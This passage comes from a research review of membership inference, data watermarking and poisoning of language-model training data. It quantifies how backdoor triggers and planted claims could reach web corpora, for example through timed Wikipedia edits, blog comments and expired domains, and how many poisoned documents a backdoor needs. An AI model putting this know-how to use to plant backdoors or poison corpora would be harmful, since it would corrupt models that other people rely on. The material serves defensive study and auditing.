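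*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in natural prose, which filters are less likely to remove than random strings. The text's owner can check for these facts after post-training by asking the model simple questions, without token probabilities. The method suits newspapers and encyclopedias poorly, because they would have to publish false facts.

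A developer who finds planted text only after training could try machine unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to remove the effect of particular data. *Hubble* tested three such methods on texts planted 256 times each, trying to erase half of the texts and keep the rest. None succeeded cleanly, and all three also damaged the model's memory of the texts to be kept.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

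An attacker could also plant text to make somebody else's data easier to detect. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this, mainly on image classifiers. The attacker adds copies of the victim's image with a wrong label. A model that didn't train on the victim's correctly labelled copy then misclassifies the image, while one that did gives the correct label more probability. The poison widens the gap between the two cases, or in LiRA's terms, increases μ_in − μ_out relative to σ. Poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data made attacks ten to a hundred times more effective. Poisoning also made secrets easier to extract from small language models trained on Wikipedia text.

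In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues tampered with a pretrained model instead of a dataset. When a victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private records, the fine-tuned model reveals more about which records were used than a normal model would. The attack worked on language models and on models that match images with text, but it requires the victim to start from the attacker's weights.

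Neither study poisoned a web crawl used to pretrain a language model, and nobody appears to have shown that this form of the attack works there. It would probably be harder, because the attacker would need to know most of the victim's text in advance, and dilution would weaken both the text and the poison. *Winter Soldier* comes closest, since its crafted texts changed what models learned during pretraining from scratch, but they exposed the owner's own dataset rather than someone else's. Researchers could settle the question for one model size with a small run in which they plant a set of target texts, add poison for a random half of them, and compare detection rates between the halves. A reasonable starting point would be a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which took about 1,130 GPU-hours in *Hubble*.

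## A rerun of OLMo 2 with documents assigned by coin flip

Most owners of text want to know whether a model was trained on a paper, encyclopedia page or forum post in which they never planted anything. In October 2026, Banaei and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported an experiment on such documents. They chose thousands of them by coin flip, much as a clinical trial assigns patients, and added them to a repeat of the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B. AI2's released model served as the control.

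### The rerun

AI2 did three mid-training runs of this model, each on 50 billion tokens, and released one as the final version instead of averaging the weights from all three, according to its *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*. That run had a known seed, so anyone can work out which text it used at each of its 23,852 updates. Each update covered 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell steadily to zero over the run.

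The KTH group started from the same pretraining checkpoint and optimizer state and trained on the same chunks in the same order, except for 24,081 chunks that they replaced with their own documents. The inserted text was 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135% of the stage's tokens.

Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. Within each source, the researchers grouped candidates by length, sorted them by how well the pretrained model already predicted them, and paired neighbours in the list. They then flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair went into the training data. The main results use 4,832 of the 7,814 pairs. In these, the inserted document appeared once, and a search of AI2's data had found no long verbatim copy of either document. The researchers used other pairs to test repeated exposures, edited versions of pages already in the training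 data, and artificial text.

The results cover only one model size, about a billion parameters, and "one exposure" means one exposure during mid-training, not during the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining before it. The group trained only one model with the insertions, so they cannot say how much the verdict on a given document would change with another seed. Detection may also have been slightly easier because each document began at the start of a chunk, which ordinary training documents often do not. The group had committed in advance to only one attack, the reference ratio. Their other analyses were exploratory, including the standardized ratio, the thresholds for each domain, the precision figures, the tests on collections, the measurements of forgetting and the comparison after post-training.

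### Gain and the within-pair contrast

The gain of a document d is the difference between its log-likelihood per token under the rerun and under the released model:

τ(d) = L(d; M_rerun) − L(d; M_released)

For an inserted document, the gain includes the effect of training on it, but also the effect of everything else that differs between the two models. Its partner's gain includes only the second part. The researchers therefore subtract one from the other and average over all N pairs:

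τ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [τ(inserted document of pair i) − τ(held-out document of pair i)]

The within-pair contrast was +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, with a standard error of 0.0004, so one exposure made a typical token about 2% more probable.

The inserted document had the larger gain in 85% of pairs. To test whether luck could explain this, the researchers randomly reversed the sign of each pair's difference, as if the coins had fallen another way. In 100,000 attempts, the average was never as large as the real one. A single exposure almost certainly leaves a trace on average.

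### Deciding about one document

When the released model is the reference, a document's reference ratio equals its gain. Across the 4,832 pairs, this score had an AUC of 0.767, but it detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. At the 1% rate, 79% of flagged documents would be members if half of the candidates were members, but only 17% would be if 5% of the candidates were.

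The trace is small compared with the variation between documents. The within-pair differences had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than their mean, so the scores of members and non-members overlap heavily. The researchers also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5%. With the reference ratio, they could not identify any, even when members made up half of the candidates.

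Attacks without a reference model did far worse. The AUC was 0.519 for average loss, 0.517 for zlib, 0.527 for Min-K% and 0.559 for Min-K%++, and none of them detected more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The scores these attacks give documents mainly reflect how predictable each document is, and the two documents in a pair were about equally predictable. OLMo-Detect, which matched texts on vocabulary and dates but not on predictability, had ranked Min-K% well above Min-K%++.

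Someone with a reference model can also take account of how reliable each document's gain is. The reference ratio treats a gain of 0.03 the same way whether it is an average over 400 tokens or 10,000. The standardized ratio divides it by an estimate of its error:

s(x) = d̄ / (s_d / √T_eff)

where d̄ is the average difference in log-probability per token between the two models, s_d is the standard deviation of those differences, and T_eff is the effective number of independent tokens. T_eff is usually below the actual count because the differences at neighbouring tokens are correlated; the median document kept 74% of its tokens. If s_d is 0.5 and the gain is 0.03, the score is 1.2 for 400 effective tokens and 6 for 10,000.

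This raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% but barely changed the AUC, which rose from 0.767 to 0.778. When half of the candidates were members, the researchers could now identify about 54 of the 4,832, while wrongly identifying three non-members as members. When members made up 5% or less of the candidates, the researchers could still identify essentially none.

A cutoff of 2.33 would have wrongly flagged 48% of the non-members, whose average score was 3.2. The score looks like a z-score, for which that cutoff should give 1% false positives. Even someone with an excellent reference model therefore needs comparable non-members to set the threshold.

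### Why forum posts were easier to detect

A single threshold for all documents has to be high enough for arXiv, the source whose non-members scored highest. An attacker who knows a document's source and has non-members from that source can set a threshold specific to it. Separate thresholds raised the overall detection rate at 1% false positives to 16.5% for the reference ratio and 31.4% for the standardized ratio. The figures below are for the reference ratio.

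| Documents inserted once | Within-pair contrast | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | +0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from AI2's snapshot | +0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | +0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | +0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Opening sections of arXiv papers | +0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

Training on a StackExchange post raised its likelihood by about as much per token as training on an arXiv paper did, but the gains varied less among posts, so members were easier to tell from non-members. If the gains were normally distributed with equal spread for members and non-members, the AUCs in the table would imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 for posts and 0.028 for papers.

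This was true even though an average over a short text is noisier. That noise accounted for 45% of the variance of the within-pair differences among the Wikipedia and StackExchange documents, compared with 9% among the papers. But papers also differed a great deal from one another in ways that scoring more of each paper could not average out. For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096, and scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

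Short, formulaic posts may be easier to detect in general, but this experiment can't establish that. Papers supplied 90% of the inserted tokens, which may alone have made their gains more uneven. The detection rates for single sources are also rough. With 1,000 StackExchange non-members, for instance, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the ten or so that happened to score highest.

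### Documents that neither model trained on

The held-out documents also gained, although neither model had trained on them. The average gain was 0.0421 nats per token for arXiv papers, 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts. A separate set of arXiv papers that had never been candidates for insertion gained 0.0440. By comparison, two of AI2's own runs with different seeds differed by an average of only 0.0001 on such documents.

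Banaei and colleagues call this spillover. The most likely explanation is that training on thousands of additional papers makes a model better at predicting papers in general. However, the gains for the other sources track the amount of inserted text less closely. The rerun also differed from AI2's run in its hardware (16 GPUs instead of 256, for example) and some of its software, which may account for part of the shift.

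For arXiv, spillover was larger than the effect of insertion itself, which was 0.0232. An inserted paper gained about 0.065 in total, and almost two thirds of that gain would have appeared if its partner had been inserted instead. If a publisher finds that its journal articles are more likely under a suspect model than under a reference model, the developer may have trained on those articles, or only on a rival's articles in the same field. The publisher cannot tell which without articles of its own that the developer certainly did not have.

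Spillover also affects how to interpret the 3.8% detection rate, because the released model lacks all the inserted documents, not just the one being tested. This makes detection harder than it would be with a counterfactual run, which by definition need only omit that one document. The held-out documents' gains varied with a standard deviation of 0.0286, compared with 0.0075 between two seeds. If members and non-members both varied by only 0.0075, a shift of 0.0221 would put roughly 70% of members above the threshold that 1% of non-members exceed. The true figure would be lower, since training surely affects some documents more than others. Still, comparison with a reference model trained on everything except one document could probably detect that document much more than 3.8% of the time.

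### Testing a collection

The evidence is much stronger for many documents together. Averaging over n pairs leaves the mean difference unchanged but divides its standard error by √n. The number of pairs needed is approximately

n = [(z_α + z_β) / d_z]²

where d_z is the mean within-pair difference divided by its standard deviation, z_α depends on the false-positive rate and z_β on the chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the test). Here d_z is 0.71. For a one-sided test with 5% false positives and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, which gives 13 pairs. When the researchers drew random sets of 13 pairs from their data, the test detected training in 81% of them. With the standardized ratio, seven pairs were enough.

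A false-positive rate of 5% is too high for a serious accusation. By the same formula, lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 31 pairs, which is still very few for a publisher. Averaging scores also works without pairing. When the researchers compared the average scores of equal-sized random groups of members and non-members, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty.

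The idea of testing a whole collection is older. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, developed a method for authors who have both published work and comparable private text, such as unused drafts. It has three steps:

1. Compute 52 membership scores for some of the published texts and some of the private ones.
2. Fit a linear model that gives more weight to the scores that best separate the two groups, since no single attack works on every kind of text.
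3. Apply those weights to the remaining texts and use a t-test to check whether the published ones look more like training data.

Maini and colleagues ran this test on Pythia with a significance threshold of 0.1, and it correctly identified the training text in all 20 parts of the Pile that they tried. A thousand texts were always enough, and about a hundred were enough for more than half of the parts. The test gave no false positives when they compared two sets of held-out text from the same part.

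In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to measure AUCs for texts of different sizes. For arXiv text and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the AUC was 0.50 for sentences, 0.70 for whole papers and 0.94 for collections of 500 papers. AUCs were much lower for other sources, at 0.55 for collections of court opinions and 0.50 for code. Combining scores helped only when the AUC for single passages was above about 0.51, because averaging cannot recover an absent signal. The 0.94 is less certain than it looks because the Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers. The 1,000 non-member collections therefore overlapped heavily, and any quirk of those papers would have appeared in all the collections.

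All of these tests assume that the suspect texts and the comparison texts differ only in whether the developer could have used them. Maini and colleagues list this as a condition and add two others: nobody else may have had access to the comparison texts, and the tester must be able to obtain the model's loss. In the KTH experiment, the coin flip guarantees the first condition, but nothing guarantees it for a real author's drafts and published chapters. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection makes this error worse, because the difference between papers and posts does not average out.

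Much subtler mismatches also cause false alarms. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested dataset inference on two groups of blog posts that the model had not trained on. The groups covered different topics, and that alone was often enough for the method to report training. The paper also points out that a dishonest author could deliberately choose unsuitable comparison texts to accuse a developer falsely. It proposes training a small model to write the comparison texts.

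Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried both versions and a third method on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. With Pile text and true held-out samples, the original version was right in 28 of 32 cases. But on OLMo 2, at all three model sizes tested, it flagged the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, as training data, although the researchers say AI2 had not trained on those questions. The researchers had compared them with each benchmark's test questions, which may differ in difficulty or style. The version with machine-written comparison texts got 12 of 32 verdicts right when it had 2,000 texts to learn from, and 23 when it had nearly the whole source.

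The figure of 13 pairs shows that a small collection contains enough evidence if the comparison is fair. A publisher can't rely on that figure in court, however, and still has the harder task of finding comparable texts that the developer never had.

### How close the reference model must be

Nobody attacking a real model would have the exact counterfactual, so Banaei and colleagues repeated the test with two references an outsider might have. One was another of AI2's three mid-training runs. It used the same data in a different order and stands in for a model the attacker retrains from the published recipe. The other was the checkpoint from just before mid-training, which anyone can download.

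| Reference model | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model (same data order) | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Retrained model (different order) | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Checkpoint before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The retrained model was almost as good as the exact counterfactual, because changing the seed adds little noise compared with the variation between documents. But it had trained on AI2's exact data. An attacker who had to reconstruct the mixture from a description would probably do worse, though the experiment did not measure how much worse.

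The downloadable checkpoint is free, but it lacks 50 billion tokens of training, and those tokens change the likelihood of some documents more than others. It can still be used for a test on a large collection.

An attacker could exceed these figures. Combining the reference ratio with Min-K% raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.816 and the detection rate from 3.8% to 5.0%. The researchers did not test the full version of LiRA or attacks that use a model's internal workings.

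### What the final checkpoint hides

If models forget, a document seen early in the stage should leave a weaker trace than one seen near the end. This difference was barely visible in the finished model, where the within-pair contrast rose by only 0.00036 for every 1,000 updates later that a document appeared, or about 0.007 over 20,000 updates. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would conclude that the model forgets very little.

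The researchers scored every document with 24 pairs of intermediate checkpoints, each pair saved at the same step of the two runs. A document's contrast stayed at zero until the model trained on that document, then jumped and decayed. Averaged over all documents, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. A thousand updates is about 2.1 billion tokens.

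| When the document appeared | Contrast at the next checkpoint | Share left at the end | Contrast at the end (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The model trained on early documents at a high learning rate, so they had a large effect on it, but most of that effect then faded. Late documents had a smaller effect, with little time to fade. These differences nearly cancel, which is why the final checkpoint appears to show no forgetting. The table probably understates the forgetting, because the first checkpoint after a document came on average 495 updates later and so missed the peak effect.

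The cancellation depends on a learning rate that falls throughout the stage. Bordt and Pawelczyk watermarked selected training text by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of it. They reduced their learning rate to zero only over the last tenth of training, and in their finished model the later watermarks were easier to detect. The timing runs in *Hubble* gave a similar result.

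*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a different kind of model, which answers search queries by generating identifiers for web pages. That model retained examples best when it saw them late in training but while the learning rate was still high enough to learn from them. It learned almost nothing from examples seen at a fifth of the peak rate or less. OLMo 2 was more sensitive, since documents inserted after update 20,000 still had a detectable effect even though the learning rate was below a fifth of its starting value.

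Later training appears to overwrite the trace. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, is far too weak to explain the 79% loss in the OLMo 2 stage. The published settings would shrink an early adjustment by less than 10% by the end of that stage. *Octen-WebGR* used no weight decay, and its model still forgot.

Larger models may hold on to single exposures for longer. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* estimated forgetting in Pythia without a second training run. It took the change in a batch's log-likelihood since just before the model trained on it, and subtracted the change in held-out text over the same period:

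effect = [Y_c(batch) − Y_before(batch)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_before(held-out)]

where Y is the average log-likelihood and c is a later checkpoint. This gives an average for the batch, not a result for one document. By this measure, memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models, so the rate of forgetting at 1 billion parameters may not carry over to much bigger ones.

### Repeated and altered copies

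The researchers inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. Detection improved more slowly at first because the variation between papers grew too.

| Exposures | Within-pair contrast | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | +0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | +0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | +0.1593 | 79% |

At 16 and 32 exposures, the contrast reached +0.3281 and +0.7258. An attacker with a very good reference model can therefore detect most papers that appear somewhere between four and eight times. Precision would still be poor in a large pool of candidates. If one candidate in 500 were a member, only 13% of the papers flagged at eight exposures would be members. The detection rates for repeated papers are approximate because each exposure level had only about 100 pairs, and one or two high-scoring non-members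 set the threshold.

One more exposure to a text was also easy to detect when the model had already trained on it. Some of the inserted Wikipedia pages and their partners had already appeared in both of AI2's training stages. Detecting another exposure to these pages had an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.874 for new Wikipedia pages, although the average effect was slightly smaller for the repeated pages.

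Developers and authors may hold different versions of the same work. To test whether this matters, the researchers inserted 278 papers in LaTeX, the markup language many scientists write in, and used text extracted from PDF files for the held-out partners. This comparison failed because the released model alone separated the two formats with an AUC of 0.84. They then scored both papers of each pair in the same format. Training on the LaTeX version raised the likelihood of the PDF version about 35% as much as that of the LaTeX version, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%). An author who tests a different version from the one used in training could therefore miss most of the evidence.

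### After post-training

Most people use post-trained models, so the researchers applied AI2's full post-training recipe to both the rerun and the released base model, with the same data, order and seeds.

| Stage | Within-pair contrast | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | +0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| After SFT | +0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| After DPO | +0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
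| After reinforcement learning | +0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

About 89% of the average effect remained after post-training, but it was noisier. At the final stage, d_z had fallen from 0.71 to 0.55, so by the formula above a collection test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13.

Post-training also changed which documents stood out. A pair's difference before post-training had a correlation of only 0.32 with its difference afterward. StackExchange posts lost most of their special vulnerability, as their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers went from 0.718 to 0.737. An outsider would find it harder to match even these results, because the reference model had gone through exactly the same post-training as the target, and few developers publish enough for an outsider to repeat it.

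## How poisoned text could get from the web into a training corpus

In most poisoning experiments, researchers add the poisoned text to the training data themselves. An outside attacker would have to publish it online, wait for a crawler to copy it, and hope that the developer's filters kept it. Researchers have mostly studied this route through measurements and simulations, since a live test could harm other people's websites and models.

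### Changed pages and short-lived edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could poison a public dataset in practice. They found one weakness in datasets that list only web addresses and another in snapshots of sites that anyone can edit.

Datasets of captioned images often contain only image addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list, and by then an address may lead to something else. If the owner lets a domain name lapse, whoever registers it next controls what later users receive. Carlini and colleagues examined 13 datasets and found that between 0.09% and 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, control of 0.01% of the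 images would have cost $60. They also registered some lapsed domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Language models are less exposed to this weakness because their developers mostly train on stored copies of pages. But a stored copy can preserve an edit that lasted only minutes. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a predictable schedule. Its editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but a false statement that is on the page when it is copied stays in that snapshot permanently.

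Carlini and colleagues estimated the size of this weakness from 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves. They measured how long editors took to reverse bad edits and how well an outsider could predict when each article would be copied. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They calculated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into a snapshot for at least 6.5% of English articles. This is a lower bound only for timing, because it ignores bans and limits on how fast people can edit, which would probably keep a real attacker below it. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tend to be more vulnerable because the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict.

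The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a hash of each image, so that users can discard any file that has changed. Most changes are harmless, so this check also discards many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had corrected it.

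However, Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. About 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with no trusted editors to check them.

### Comments on other people's pages

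Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders can add to pages they do not own, such as comments under a blog post. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that an attempt to add text to a randomly chosen page ends with that text in the training corpus:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

where each probability assumes success at the earlier steps.

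Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in their own copies of the pages, and posted nothing on real sites. They then processed the altered pages with the open tools used for Olmo 3. One program extracts the text from the page's code and discards menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that break simple rules, for example on length or repetition, pages that do not appear to be in English, and pages that a classifier rates as low in quality.

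| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Inserted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the probability that an attempt ends up in the corpus, P(included), is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus needs about n/P(included) attempts. For 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, that is roughly 190,000 attempts. Most of these would fail at once because the page has no comments. Only about 6,300 would result in a comment, a number that Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

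The comment's wording had little effect on whether a page passed the filters, which evaluate whole pages. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not significantly more often than altered pages, at 5.5%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not rise significantly.

They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than the 0.067% of Dolma 3 that comes from Wikipedia. This comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents after it. An attacker would also have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

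### What the simulation leaves out

The estimate assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments. In a separate count of about 373,000 such pages, 23% had forms that accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages passed the later steps as often as the rest, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts.

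Graf and colleagues tested posting comments only on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, and the researchers did not measure how many comments these would stop. If filters and moderators stopped nine in ten, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts. The crawler would also have to return to the page while the comment was still there. However, an attacker who chose pages selectively might do better than the average for random ones.

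All the survival rates come from a single open pipeline. The comments, at about 50 tokens each, were also much shorter than the poison in earlier experiments. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens. Graf and colleagues trained small models on such comments to shift their preferences between rival companies, but did not test whether 250 texts this short could plant a backdoor.

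### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertisers can also put text on pages they do not own, but this route fails because Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. On most sites, an advertising network chooses the advertisement when a visitor's browser runs a script on the page. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders.

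Some other crawlers run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in a full browser. Three quarters of the slots then showed advertisements inside frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but the researchers found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code in it. They did not study sponsored articles or advertisements that a site's owner places directly.

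Poison that passes the filters may still be altered before training, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. To test how this rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds into pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph.

| Poison | Share surviving the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
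| Compliance with a harmful request, after a trigger | Answer 70.0%; trigger 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning of a sentence but drops odd strings, such as the trigger a backdoor depends on. If a developer paraphrased every page, an attacker would need around 16 million attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 gibberish documents into the corpus. For a planted claim, the attacker would need only about 290,000. The result comes from one model and one rewriting instruction, so other methods may remove more or less of the poisoned text.

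### State media in training corpora

Governments already publish a great deal of text meant to influence people, and some of it reaches training corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages. The articles come from editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets under government control.

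State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013, but government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. Most of the recent rise probably came from independent publishers blocking crawlers, since the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. State media can be a major source in languages with little other text online. They supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets accounted for almost 60% of the state media pages in each language.

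These pages passed through a real filtering pipeline, so they are better evidence than a simulation would be that such text can reach a corpus. They do not show what a model learns from it. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and others, published in 2026, in which continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### The Pravda network

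The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network has few readers, and one of its English sites had about 955 visitors a month. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably designed to influence language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

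NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) is the best-known audit of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Only 56 responses linked to Pravda articles.

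Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. They gave four chatbots the same 13 prompts, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while describing the claim as unverified or disputed. All the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions about subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

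The two audits' results differ partly because of their prompts and scoring. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to produce misinformation, and it counted a repeated claim even when the chatbot urged caution. The smaller study also covered fewer chatbots and claims. A data void doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign either, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues accept they cannot exclude deliberate targeting, but think the network's indiscriminate copying makes it unlikely.

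### Training or live search

Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker poisoned a deployed model through its pretraining data. The chatbot audits cannot show whether this has happened, because many of the chatbots searched the web while answering. A chatbot that links to an article has probably just retrieved it, and NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Live search alone can also change an answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media articles along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims without any further training.

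More recent audits have the same limitation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the think tank Demos reported in July 2026 that about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified claims from a Russian organization under EU sanctions. Demos drew particular attention to false material on credible-looking sites that chatbots find through search.

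*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, comes closer to testing what a model was trained on. DFRLab gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been trained as a chatbot. The model completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article, which contained a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, had appeared in Common Crawl at least 17 times in 2023.

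This is good evidence that the article's text was in the training data, but not that the model would repeat the claim when asked an ordinary question. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair if it means only that the data contains propaganda.

DFRLab could not test the Pravda network in this way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The number of pages from the network's English site in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion items in each release. DFRLab cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern, but in that experiment the model learned to respond to a rare trigger, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with many accurate reports.

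Other campaigns left less trace. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. A failed extraction is only weak evidence that Meta's filters removed the text. Articles on the websites of Glassbridge, a Chinese network, load through scripts, as advertisements do, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Press releases circulated through the network did not depend on scripts, and the model completed one almost word for word.

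The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none, but outsiders cannot run the same check on the training data of most commercial language models.

Researchers could get a clearer answer about the Pravda network from an open model trained on web pages from 2025 or later. They could find the network's articles in the corpus, repeat the training without them, and ask both models the same questions with search turned off. Olmo 3 is unsuitable because Ettinger and colleagues took its Common Crawl pages from releases up to late 2024, when the archive held very few pages from the network's English site.

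## Whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of documents

The estimate that an attacker would need 190,000 attempts at posting comments assumes that 250 poisoned documents are enough to create a backdoor. Earlier work instead held the poisoned share of the training data constant, and for a large model even a tiny share is many documents.

### Why the two answers diverge

Zhang and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.1% in the work that introduced the gibberish backdoor. Compute-optimal training of a model with 13 billion parameters takes 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues made averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker would need about 155,000 of them. For a model with 600 million parameters, the same rate comes to about 7,000 documents. If success depends instead on the number of documents, the attacker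 needs the same few hundred for both models. Larger models would then be easier targets, since a bigger corpus offers more places to put the documents.

An attacker might need a share of the data because more clean text gives a model more time to forget the poisoned documents, as with the dilution of planted text in the *Hubble* models. But clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does not directly contradict the backdoor, and a fixed number of documents might be enough. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution.

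Earlier experiments could not settle whether an attacker needs a share of the data or a fixed number of documents. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed poisoning rate also meant a fixed number of poisoned documents.

### The 72 training runs

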